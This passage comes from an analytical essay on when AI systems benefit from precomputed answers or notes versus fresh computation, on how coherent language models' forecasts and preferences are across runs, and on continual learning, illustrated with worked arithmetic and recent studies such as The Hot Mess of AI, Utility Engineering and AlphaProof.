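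It comes closer to holding when the missing information could change the whole task. *IdleSpec* (2026) tests agents that prepare while they wait for a web search or another tool to return a result. On two sets of research questions, Lin and colleagues' method lowered average accuracy from 50.5 to 50.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 33.2 to 29.4 percent for a small Qwen model, and raised it from 30.9 to 31.0 percent for a small Gemma model. *IdleSpec* attributes the losses to false guesses in the notes, which misled later reasoning.

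Their own method drafts some plans on the assumption that the tool will return something useful and others on the assumption that it won't. Once the result arrives, the agent can use these plans or depart from them. The method raised the three averages to 55.6, 35.5 and 40.0 percent. It resembles Savage's policy for every contingency, but it covers only two contingencies and looks only one step ahead. The comparison suggests that an agent can prepare for an unpredictable event if it doesn't commit to one guess, although the researchers were testing a rival to their own method and one of the two sets had only 50 questions.

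### Storing a model's likely outputs

A more extreme proposal is to prepare finished answers. *Probabilistic Language Tries* (Magarshak, 2026) starts from a tree in which each path is a sequence of tokens and each branch is labeled with the model's probability for the next token. If the first token is B with probability 0.30 and A follows B with probability 0.50, the path BA has probability 0.15. Before launch, the operator would run the model on the most probable inputs and store the outputs. The system would return stored outputs for common requests, adapt them for near matches, and run the full model only for the rest.

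The paper contains proofs and arithmetic but no experiments. Its main theorem compares two stores of the same size. One holds the outputs for the most probable inputs from the start, and the other fills up based on the requests it receives. The first has a lower expected cost per request early on, which is plausible because the second begins empty. But the theorem is wrong about how large this advantage is and how long it lasts.

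Suppose that each store has room for 20 outputs, that 20 inputs have a probability of almost 5 percent each, and that a 21st is very rare. According to the theorem, the advantage after 200 requests should be at least 1.25 percent of the computation a stored output saves. But the chance that a given common input has not come up by then is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500, so the actual advantage is about 0.0035 percent. The proof adds up the waiting times for the 20 inputs, as if each wait began only when the previous one ended. It therefore uses an average of 400 requests for all of them to appear, when the correct average is about 72.

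The theorem also leaves out the computation needed to fill the store. Magarshak accounts for it separately, assuming a million possible inputs that follow a Zipf distribution with an exponent of 1. The 1,000 most common inputs would make up about 52 percent of requests, so after about 1,900 requests the store would have saved as much computation as it took to fill.

A fairer comparison is with a store that keeps each output after a user first requests it. If the store has enough room, the full model runs only once for each distinct input. Preparing outputs in advance can't reduce that number of runs, only move them to a time when computation is cheaper. Preparing an output is therefore worthwhile only if t times the probability that anyone ever requests it is greater than 1. The thousandth most common input has about a 12 percent chance of appearing in 1,900 requests, so its output is just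 worth preparing at t = 10 but not at t = 1.

All of this assumes that requests arrive independently from a fixed distribution already available to the model. A language model's probabilities reflect how often things appeared in its training text, so using them to fill a store assumes that past frequency predicts future requests. Magarshak acknowledges that real requests come in bursts and change over time.

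*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 6.12 billion requests to one company's models. The volume and type of requests changed over the year. The paper studied the reuse of work on the shared beginnings of prompts, which is easier to reuse than a complete answer, and found that much of this reuse took place within short periods. Even for this work, advanced methods for choosing what to keep often did worse than discarding the oldest or least recently used item.

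Stores of complete answers can also return wrong ones, because two similar questions may need different answers. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, tested a system that used the first tenth of a stream of queries to decide how similar two questions had to be to share an answer. It aimed to give wrong answers to at most 1 percent of queries, but after the topics changed it gave wrong answers to between 11 and 13 percent. Their own system keeps checking a sample of its reused answers against fresh ones, and it stayed within its limit in every test. At the 1 percent limit, however, it could reuse answers for only about 26 percent of chat prompts and 7 percent of web searches, compared with 52 percent in Magarshak's illustration.

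### Notes that make answers agree

Lin and colleagues measure predictability and reuse directly, but they score each answer only against the correct one, not against the model's other answers. High accuracy guarantees some agreement. If a model answers each of two questions correctly 90 percent of the time, both answers are right, and therefore consistent, at least 80 percent of the time. When at least one answer is wrong, accuracy doesn't show whether the two are consistent.

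Answers based on shared notes could fit together and still be wrong. Suppose that a model preparing for questions about Sofia's toys doubles the 33 blocks but not the 5 stuffed animals, and so records 71 action figures instead of 76. It then calculates that she had 266 items before buying the tube, and that the tube held 54 balls. If users later ask for these three numbers, all three answers will be wrong, even though they are consistent with each other and 266 and 54 add up to 320.

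A model that worked out each answer separately might make this mistake only once. It could say that Sofia had 271 items before and bought 54 balls, which adds up to 325. That is incoherent, but the conflict is a sign that something has gone wrong. When the answers all rely on the shared notes, they agree with each other, so this warning disappears. A checker could still find the mistake by comparing the answers with the original description, if someone has kept it.

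Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, shows how much that matters. In one example, a model uses a wrong cost of $27 for 9 pens at $2 each, and so calculates a purchase total of $55 instead of $46. If its notes keep the $55 but drop the quantities and prices, telling it that the cost of the pens is wrong doesn't help, because it can't recalculate the total. Four of the eight models Kwon compared tended to repeat the wrong total with confidence, but declined to answer when the notes were empty. Notes of the same length that kept the quantities and prices instead of the total made the error correctable. Lin and colleagues' method is open to this problem because the notes replace the original context.

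Adding a correction alongside a model's saved notes is less reliable than rewriting the notes. In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, Shepard (2026) saved an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's processed version of a text and later supplied a correction alongside it. On questions that required combining two facts, the model used the correction only about a third of the time. When the correction named the question it applied to, the model used it more than nine-tenths of the time, but it accepted false corrections worded that way almost as often.

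## Language models that reason before they answer

Anyone who concludes that new decisions need fresh computation also assumes that fresh computation makes decisions coherent. Developers can often test this assumption in language models that reason before they answer by switching the reasoning on or off and comparing the results.

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the program running it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The process then repeats with the lengthened text. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, largely by rewarding correct final answers. The model can try an approach, correct a mistake or start again, using what it has written as working memory. Its weights stay fixed throughout, unlike those of a program that trains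 on the single problem it is solving.

Because of the random draws, two runs on the same subject can reason differently. Suppose someone asks a model whether a new restaurant will still be open in two years. The model starts from how often new restaurants close and answers 60 percent. In a separate conversation, someone asks whether the same restaurant will have closed by then. This time the model starts from its excellent reviews and answers 20 percent. Both lines of reasoning are sensible, but the probabilities add up to 80 percent when they should add up to 100. Someone who could bet on both outcomes at those odds would make a sure profit. Checking either answer more carefully might not reveal the problem, because neither run has access to the other.

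Longer reasoning also creates more opportunities for error. If each step has a 1 percent chance of an error that changes the answer, and nothing corrects it, about 18 percent of 20-step runs and about 87 percent of 200-step runs will contain at least one. The errors occur at different steps in different runs, so the answers vary.

### Steady errors and scattered errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error comes from this kind of scatter. They put each question to the same model at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

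error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and their average. The researchers call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

For a multiple-choice question, one can write each answer as a list of probabilities, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Suppose there are four options, A is correct, and three models each answer ten times.

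| Ten answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A six times, B twice, C once, D once | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 72.5% |
| A four times, B six times | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| B ten times | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |

The first model's average answer is 0.6 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 each for C and D. Its squared distance from the correct answer is 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.22. This model is right most often, yet it has the highest variance share, because its mistakes follow no pattern. The third model is wrong every time and has a variance share of zero. Hägele and colleagues used a similar split based on log loss for their main results, but the squared version gave much the same results.

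### Longer reasoning, larger models and repeated answers

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, all from 2025. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about how a model would respond to situations such as being disconnected. On one of the least stable of these questions, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options in almost every run.

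On every task, the variance share rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. This could be because hard questions take longer and produce more erratic mistakes. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer runs had a much higher variance share, although their accuracy was about the same. But a run may become long because its reasoning has gone wrong, so the comparison doesn't prove that length causes the higher variance share.

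By contrast, giving a model a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy on the science questions and slightly reduced the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that larger budgets leave more room to backtrack and correct errors. So a developer who allows more reasoning can expect somewhat steadier answers, but should be suspicious of a run that takes much longer than usual.

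Larger Qwen3 models had a lower variance share on the easiest general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, the share stayed level or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. The share can rise even when a model's answers become both more accurate and more consistent. For example, if bias² falls from 0.6 to 0.1 and variance falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the share rises from 40 to 67 percent.

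The researchers saw the same pattern in small transformers trained to imitate an optimization program, moving step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, which the researchers take to mean that they learned the objective sooner than they learned to follow long sequences of steps reliably. The networks always output the most probable token, so the variance came from different starting points, not random draws. This is a simple case of a network learning in training to carry out a search, and its search became less reliable as it went on.

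Averaging several answers reduces scatter more dependably. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, as statistical theory predicts, and bias stayed the same. For the first model in the table, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 0.58 to 0.058 and its share of the error from 72.5 to about 21 percent. This takes ten times as much computation, and it works badly for agents that act in the world, because actions such as deleting a file can't be averaged.

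### Disagreement between runs is not a violation of the axioms

Hägele and colleagues use "incoherence" to mean inconsistency between runs, mixed with a comparison to the correct answer, which is not what the word means in decision theory. A model that always assigns a probability of 0.51 to both an event and its negation has no variance, but a bettor can still exploit it. Another model might pick one of two coherent sets of forecasts at random before each conversation and use it throughout. Its answers would vary a great deal between conversations but never conflict within one.

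Whether the second model is incoherent depends on what counts as the agent. If each conversation is a separate agent, the model resembles a group of people who disagree, each of whom may be coherent. If a company uses the model for thousands of related decisions, it is more natural to treat all the runs as one agent. A bettor could then buy a ticket on an event from a run that assigns it a low probability and sell the ticket at a higher price to a run that assigns it a high probability.

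Scatter between runs is therefore one source of incoherence in this larger agent, and averaging can reduce it. Suppose that a model's probabilities for the restaurant staying open and for its closing each vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the averages add up to 100 percent, the sum of one answer to each question will typically differ from 100 percent by about 7 points. Averaging 25 runs on each question reduces the typical difference to about 1.4 points. But if the wording of the questions shifts the averages to 60 and 20 percent, averaging more runs will not bring the total to 100. Researchers have to compare answers to different questions to find conflicts of that kind.

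### Do a model's forecasts fit together?

Paleka and colleagues, whose forecaster repaired its own answers at decision time, also measured how often models' forecasts conflict with one another. They used ten checks based on the rules of probability. One requires the probabilities of an event and its negation to add up to 100 percent. Another requires the probability that two events both happen to equal the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first.

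They scored each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee from it. For an event with probability p and a negation with probability q, the score is

−2·ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

This is zero when p and q add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 score about 0.01, the researchers' threshold for failing a check. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 is also 0.1 away from 1, but this pair scores almost six times as much, because an error of a few percentage points matters more when an event is nearly certain or nearly impossible.

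OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on 58 percent of questions from prediction markets and 52 percent of questions based on news articles. It did almost as badly when the second question only paraphrased the first. It failed less often, between 18 and 27 percent of the time, when one event implied another and the first only had to be no more probable than the second. Reasoning before each answer didn't guarantee coherence. These figures don't show how much reasoning helped, since the researchers couldn't run the same model without it.

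On some checks, forecasters with more violations also tended to be less accurate. For the check on conditional probabilities, the correlation across forecasters between violations and Brier scores was 0.92 on the prediction-market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For negation, it was 0.60 on the prediction-market questions and −0.36 on the news questions. A developer who chose a model for its accuracy might therefore get one that was coherent about conditional probabilities but not about negations.

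The questions also leave out many of the unfamiliar combinations that the argument is about. To build checks that involve several events, Paleka and colleagues had a model score about 2,000 combinations for relevance and kept the 200 that scored highest. They wanted to avoid questions such as how much SpaceX will be worth if rice production in Sri Lanka rises by 40 percent. Few people would ask that, but an agent in an open-ended environment may well have to combine facts that nobody has combined before.

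### Do its preferences fit together?

The best-known study of preferences gives a different picture. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of events from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then looked for cycles like the one in the job candidate's preferences. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. The rate fell steadily as models became more capable, and was below 1 percent in the largest models. But 500 events form about 20.7 million triples, so even a rate of 0.1 percent would leave a trader about 20,000 cycles to look for.

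The researchers also fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Since models sometimes answer the same question differently, they gave each event a bell curve of possible utilities instead of a single number. The chance that a model prefers x to y is then

Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where μ is an event's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time. These functions predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models also came closer to valuing lotteries at their expected utility.

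The prompt told the models to reply with only "A" or "B", which left no room for written reasoning, and few of the 124,750 possible pairs of events can have appeared as a choice in any training text. The results are therefore evidence about coherence that models acquired in training, and they count against the claim that coherence in new decisions needs much fresh computation. But the researchers pooled each model's answers over repeated runs and both orders of the options, so a model that always chose the first option would appear indifferent even though its individual answers contradicted one another. The preferences also carried over only partly to free-form questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. On these questions, even the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility only a little more than 60 percent of the time.

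Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, object that one can often fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that the real test is whether the preferences extend to altered cases. They took 100 statements of the same kind, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers a good generator to a bicycle, it should also prefer an excellent generator to the bicycle. If it doesn't, but still prefers the excellent generator to the good one, its preferences form a cycle.

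The models ranked the versions correctly about 97 percent of the time when they compared them directly with each other. They did much worse when they compared the versions with the unrelated statements. On average, only 59.5 percent of the seven-point curves never fell as the versions improved. The researchers set the models to choose the most probable token each time, which should remove most random variation between runs, so such variation is unlikely to explain all of the failures.

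They tested six models with and without reasoning. The table gives the percentage of curves that never fall and the percentage with a statistically clear upward trend.

| Model | Never falls, without reasoning | Never falls, with reasoning | Clear trend, without reasoning | Clear trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
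| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the first measure for five of the six models, and by a large amount for the three versions of GPT-5.4, but it lowered the second measure for all six. Flat curves would explain both changes. If a model chooses the bicycle over every version of the generator, its curve neither falls nor rises. Such a preference is coherent and may be reasonable. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models becoming more decisive and less responsive to the differences between versions. The test is also strict, because a curve fails if the model's choice changes in the wrong direction just once in 20 trials.

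These results conflict with the idea that coherence simply grows with size. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 in both conditions, and the smallest version with reasoning did better than the largest without it. The two studies measured different things, so larger models could have fewer preference cycles among a fixed set of events without extending their preferences more consistently to altered events.

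Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested four axioms that together imply expected-utility maximization:

- Completeness requires an agent to be able to rank any two options.
- Transitivity rules out cycles.
- Continuity requires that some gamble between the best and worst of three options be exactly as good as the middle one.
- Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third one should not change their order. The common answers to Allais's gambles violate it.

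Across several model families, models that reasoned complied with the axioms more often than those that didn't. One small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, also chose between gambles and sure payments almost exactly by expected value. But it strongly preferred a gamble with known odds of 50 percent to one with unknown odds. If it has this preference whichever outcome wins the prize, no probability function fits its choices, because the function would have to give each of the unknown gamble's two outcomes a probability below 50 percent.

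A prompt describing fear made the same model refuse nearly every gamble, and one describing anger made it accept some with a negative expected value. Its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly, so it had largely switched from one fairly consistent set of preferences to another. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning improved compliance but also strengthened these shifts. More computation at decision time can therefore make a model's choices more consistent within one context while making them differ more between contexts.

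None of these studies varies how familiar a decision is. A direct test would keep a logical relation fixed, such as that between a question and its negation, and move the subject step by step away from anything in the training text. The closest evidence is Ajayi and colleagues' comparison of topics. With reasoning, 89 percent of the curves for statements about life and species never fell, compared with only 39 percent for statements about personal freedom, and reasoning tended to help least where models were least coherent to begin with. The researchers suggest that reasoning draws out values already learned in training rather than creating new ones. If so, it might help least with decisions for which training provided little guidance. But the two topics had only four and three sets of statements, and personal freedom is a subject people disagree about, not an unfamiliar one, since they write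 about it constantly.

### Small changes to easy questions

Even a slight change to a familiar question can make a model fail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, each built around a question that at least one leading model had answered wrongly at least once.

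The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Some of this drop is expected by chance, because four independent answers that are each right 97 percent of the time are all right only about 89 percent of the time. All five models had the ability to answer, since each got at least one correct answer in every question family. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

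Visual questions produced 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text and symbols. A model that miscounts the mugs may reason correctly from the wrong number. KataGo's search was similarly limited when its network misjudged ring-shaped groups.

Like the error measure of Hägele and colleagues, this test compares answers with the truth. It can reveal some conflicts, because two different counts of the same mugs can't both be right. But a model that miscounted the same way every time would score worse than one that was right half the time, even though the first model's beliefs about the mugs might be entirely consistent.

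### New games and old conjectures

The ARC-AGI tests were designed to require new thinking. The first two versions consist of visual puzzles, each with its own rule. In March 2026, models that answer without reasoning still did poorly on the first version, while models that reason before answering had made substantial progress. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of interactive games whose rules players have to discover as they play.

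ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho, submitted in July 2026, that scored 100 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games at a total cost of $2,986. Developers can study these games in advance, so the result is weaker evidence about novelty than a score on hidden games would be. People who took the test received about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, so Tycho's run cost as much as about 234 human attempts. Most of that fee paid for people's time. The energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game if bought as electricity. Scores also typically level off as a model reasons for longer, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

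The designs of these systems suggest how a program can keep its decisions consistent in an unfamiliar setting. Tycho keeps one growing conversation for each game and can have a separate component write a program that simulates the rules. It tests this program against what has happened and uses it to plan. Another entry, Retrodict, requires any proposed rule to reproduce the recorded history of the game before the system uses a move on it. GPT-6 Astra carries forward notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans in its own compact algebraic notation. In each case, later decisions draw on the same record as earlier ones, whereas two separate conversations about a restaurant share no such record.

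Models have also settled research problems that people had failed to solve for generations. Among recent advances, Kelly and colleagues list a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture related to prime numbers, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They also list formally verified, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. No training text could have contained the answer to an open problem. Novelty alone therefore doesn't stop a trained system with enough computation, and methods learned on old problems can evidently help with very new ones.

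A solved problem is much weaker evidence that a model's choices cohere, because a mathematician needs only one successful attempt. If each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a proof, 5,000 independent runs will find at least one about 99 percent of the time. The failed runs can contradict one another without doing any harm, since the checker rejects them. Most decisions have no such checker, and an agent faces the combined consequences of all its choices.

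A bettor trying to exploit a model's incoherence needs to find only one contradiction. If the model contradicts itself on just 1 in 1,000 groups of related questions, a bettor who tries 1,000 independent groups has about a 63 percent chance of finding one. With 5,000 groups, the chance is about 99 percent, the same as the mathematician's chance of finding a proof.

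## Programs that keep learning after training

A model with fixed weights becomes more outdated every month. If a forecasting model finished training in January, its weights can't reflect which restaurants closed in June, and its estimate of how often restaurants close may also be out of date. Its developer can retrain it periodically, let it keep learning while in use, or have it do enough computation at decision time to make up for what it missed.

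### How often to retrain

Suppose that retraining costs C and removes all the loss that comes from drift, and that the loss per decision then grows by δ with each decision. After n decisions the losses add up to about δn²/2. A developer who retrains every n decisions therefore pays an average of

C/n + δn/2

per decision. Retraining less often lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, at n = √(2C/δ), and the average cost there is √(2Cδ).

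If C is 1 million and δ is 0.002, it is best to retrain about every 31,600 decisions, and the average cost is about 63 per decision. Fresh computation is better if it costs less than that. The exact interval matters little, since retraining twice or half as often raises the average cost by only 25 percent.

If the world doesn't change, training that saves any computation per decision will save more than it used once the decision has recurred often enough, but if the world drifts, it may never do so. Suppose a fresh answer takes 50 units of computation. After one round of training, the trained answers take less for 25,000 decisions, but the saving shrinks steadily from 50 units to zero and averages 25. The total saving is 625,000 units, which is less than the 1 million used in training, however many decisions follow.

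Continued training works less well for rare decisions. If a type of decision comes up once in every 100 decisions and needs its own training, the world changes 100 times as much between uses. For that type, δ is 0.2 and the average cost rises to about 632 per use. A fresh answer can then cost ten times as much as before and still be the better choice.

If a small update with a cost of 1 could do the work of each full retraining, the best interval would fall to about 32 decisions and the average cost to about 0.06. That is a strong assumption, but each small update would have only 32 decisions' worth of drift to correct. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), a programme for building agents that never stop learning, adds that an agent can learn slowly about parts of its environment while they seem stable and speed up when they start to change. This is consistent with the formula, because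 each part of the environment has its own δ.

### Adjusting to a world that stays the same

Sutton, Koop and Silver showed in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (2007) that continual learning can be useful even if the world doesn't change. They compared a learner that converges, or settles on the best single solution, with one that tracks, or keeps adjusting to its current situation.

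Koop (2008) gives the details of their small example in *Investigating Experience*. A program wanders at random around a ring of 20 positions, ten black and ten white, with each colour in one block. Now and then it looks at the colour beneath it, and before each look it must give the probability that the colour will be black. It can store only one number, w, which it converts into the probability 1/(1 + e^−w). After each look it adds α(s − y) to w, where α sets the speed of learning, s is 1 for black and 0 for white, and y is the probability it gave.

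The best fixed prediction is a 50 percent chance of black, which has a log loss of 0.69. A learner with α = 4 also starts at 50 percent, but it raises the probability of black to 88 percent after seeing black once and to 92 percent after seeing it again. If it then sees white, the probability of black falls to 23 percent. The program usually stays within one colour for a while, so its last observation predicts the next one well. When it looked on half of its steps, tracking cut the loss to 0.24, about the same as always giving the true colour a probability of 79 percent. The loss was 0.10 when it looked on 80 percent of steps and 0.45 when it looked on 20 percent.

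A program that learned too fast did worse than one that always answered 50 percent, because w could become so extreme that it took many looks to recover. A second learning rule could find a good speed by itself. From starting values between 0.1 and 10, α settled between 4.7 and 4.9, within the range that Koop had found best by trial. When looks were rare, it also helped to let the program forget a little, by letting its prediction slide back towards 50 percent between looks.

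The advantage of tracking here depends on the program's tiny memory. A larger program could keep a running estimate of its position on the ring, much as a language model keeps its context, and adjust its predictions without changing its weights.

### Learning afresh in every game of Go

The second test used Go on a five-by-five board. Two programs judged positions by adding up learned weights for small patterns of stones. The converging program learned its weights from 250,000 games against itself and then kept them fixed. The tracking program started every game with random weights. Before each move, it learned from 10,000 practice games against itself, all starting from the current position.

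| Largest pattern | Number of patterns | Games won by the tracking program | Its computing time per game | Training time for its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 75 | 62.5% | 3.5 min | 10.1 min |
| 2×2 | 1,371 | 80.5% | 5.7 min | 13.8 min |
| 3×3 | 178,518 | 86.5% | 9.1 min | 22.2 min |

In one of Koop's positions, Black must play near a corner to save a group of stones. The converging program plays in the centre, because a stone there is usually worth more. The tracking program finds the corner move, because its weights have to be right for only one game.

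The computing times make the tracking program look more efficient than it would be in normal use, because the researchers trained a new converging program for every game. A player would normally train one and keep it, and tracking would then use more computation in total from the third game onwards. That computation produces better moves, as it would in a search, and tracking is best seen as fresh computation that works by learning.

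Silver, Sutton and Müller (2008), in *Sample-Based Learning and Search with Permanent and Transient Memories*, combined the two approaches on a nine-by-nine Go board. Their program keeps a permanent set of pattern weights learned from 100,000 games against itself. It also has a temporary set, which it clears at the start of each game and trains before each move on games simulated from the current position. The program adds the scores from both sets and converts the total into a probability of winning, so the temporary weights correct the permanent ones. For instance, the permanent weights can learn that a shape called the empty triangle is usually bad, while the temporary weights learn that it is good in the current position.

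Koop reports 200-game tests of each version against GnuGo, a standard opponent, at its weakest setting. The program won 5 percent of games with only the permanent memory, 18 percent with only the temporary memory and 1,000 simulated games per move (about half a second), and 32 percent with both memories. With 10,000 simulated games per move, the combined version won 57 percent against GnuGo at full strength.

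The temporary memory also made the search more efficient. An ordinary Monte Carlo tree search evaluates each position separately, so if White threatens to cut a group in two, the search has to find the right reply again in every line of play. Silver and colleagues' program learns the reply as a pattern and reuses it wherever the pattern appears. Its simulations repeat the same decisions thousands of times, which makes those decisions worth learning from even though they will never come up in another game.

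### Is the world always too big?

In 2024 Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton named the general idea behind these results the big world hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the world is much bigger than any agent in it, so an agent can't store a good response to everything and should use its limited capacity on what it currently faces. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2018) notes that an agent larger than its environment, by contrast, could hold an exact model of the environment and think through the consequences of every possible action.

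One objection is that larger models may not need to keep learning after training. A learner with one number needs to track its position on a ring, but a network with trillions of weights might store good responses to nearly everything it will meet. The searchless chess network supports this objection, since it played at grandmaster level on Lichess without adapting to its opponents. The Go results are some evidence against it, because the tracking program's lead widened as both programs gained more patterns. That evidence is limited, though, because even the largest version was tiny by current standards and its judgments were simple weighted sums.

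*The World Is Bigger!*, a 2025 paper, replies that an agent is part of its environment, so it remains limited whatever its capacity. The paper measures how well an agent keeps adapting by learning new predictions. In its experiments, deep linear networks adapted better as they grew, while deep nonlinear networks, the kind in general use, struggled to keep adapting. This is a problem for both sides, because agents need to keep learning if the world is too big to learn in advance, and standard networks may be bad at it.

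The reply shows that some limit always exists, but not that the limit matters for a given task. A thermostat, for example, is much smaller than the world and works well without learning. The hypothesis is more convincing when the environment contains other agents with comparable resources, because they grow too. KataGo's world became bigger after its training had ended because other Go programs learned to beat it.

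### Training for a single problem

AlphaProof, a system that proves mathematical statements in the formal language Lean, trains for decisions that will come up only once, even though the break-even rule seems to rule this out. Google DeepMind described how it works in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) and published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025.

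AlphaProof combines a language model with the learning method of AlphaZero. It searches for a proof or a disproof, Lean checks the result, and each success adjusts the model's weights. It trained this way on millions of problems in the weeks before the 2024 Olympiad. During the contest, it continued training on self-generated variations of each problem until it could solve the original. Rute (2024), relaying an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, gives the examples of trying to prove a statement only for even numbers, rational numbers or numbers below some limit. According to Lemmata's *AlphaProof and the IMO*, the adjustments from this extra training applied only to the problem at hand.

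AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five of the 609 contestants solved. A second system solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. The systems solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for the others, whereas contestants had nine hours for all six.

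By the break-even rule, a decision that comes up once is worth training for only if min(d, L) − c is greater than C. That can happen if search with the existing weights would take far longer than the training, and if failing to solve the problem would mean a large loss. AlphaProof can train for a problem that occurs once because it can generate as many variations of it as it needs, and what it learns from the easy ones helps with the original. An agent can do this only if it can tell which practice attempts succeeded. Lean can check proofs, but someone choosing a career can't practise on a thousand variations of that choice and check the results.

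*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) argues for this approach with language models. A model can improve on its previous attempts when they are in its prompt, but unless its weights change, it is like a student who never absorbs the ideas behind an assignment. The paper's method therefore keeps training the model on its own attempts at the problem.

It is unclear how much learning after training still adds for the strongest models. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten problems whose main results had not advanced for at least a decade. OpenAI said each cost under $2,000 in tokens, which suggests that the model reasoned with its weights fixed. That figure excludes any problems the model tried and failed to solve, so the average cost per success may be higher.

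AlphaProof discards its adjustments after each problem, so its answers to different problems come from different sets of weights. This does no harm when Lean checks every proof, but forecasts or plans from separately adjusted models would have no such check.

### Models that pause to process what they have read

Some language models update themselves at intervals while they work, in what researchers call sleep. In a version by Lee, McLeish and colleagues, the model wrote recent text into fast-changing weights and then cleared the text from its working memory. Longer sleep made the model better at recalling and reasoning about the cleared text in artificial tests, but the model lost any information that the weights failed to capture.

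Lee, Zhang and colleagues tried a more cautious version in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (November 2026), which keeps all the text and leaves the weights unchanged. After every 256 tokens, the model makes one or more extra passes over them to refine its key-value cache, the stored internal results it uses to predict later tokens. The largest models had 1.2 billion parameters.

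On programming code that was newer than their training data, models with one extra pass predicted as well as ordinary models that had read 2.1 times as much of the code. With three extra passes, they matched ordinary models that had read 2.39 times as much. The ordinary models did better at the very start of a text. The researchers take this to mean that sleep makes a model rely less on memorized knowledge and more on what it has just read, which an agent needs to do in an unfamiliar setting.

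Three extra passes add only 7.6 percent to the time taken to write an answer after a prompt of 128,000 tokens, but they roughly quadruple the computation used in training and the wait before the first word of the answer. Lee and colleagues expect the method to be worthwhile when a model will be used enough to make up for the extra training computation. The ability to adapt to new material therefore also requires computation in advance, which repeated use can justify even if no two texts are alike.

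The benefit was largest just after each sleep and usually shrank until the next one. This resembles the cycle of drift and retraining, but here the researchers suspect that the model prepares best for the tokens that come soonest. In one test, sleep also did damage, because later passes overwrote features that the model still needed and its errors jumped at the boundaries. The jumps stopped when the researchers added a learned gate that controls how much of the old notes to keep.

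A model of this kind can't lose older knowledge from its weights, because they never change. The experiments therefore don't show how much a model would forget if it updated its weights for months. Silver and colleagues' Go program avoids such forgetting by storing its permanent memory separately from the memory it clears, but it keeps nothing it learns from a game's simulations after the game ends.

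### When an update contradicts earlier choices

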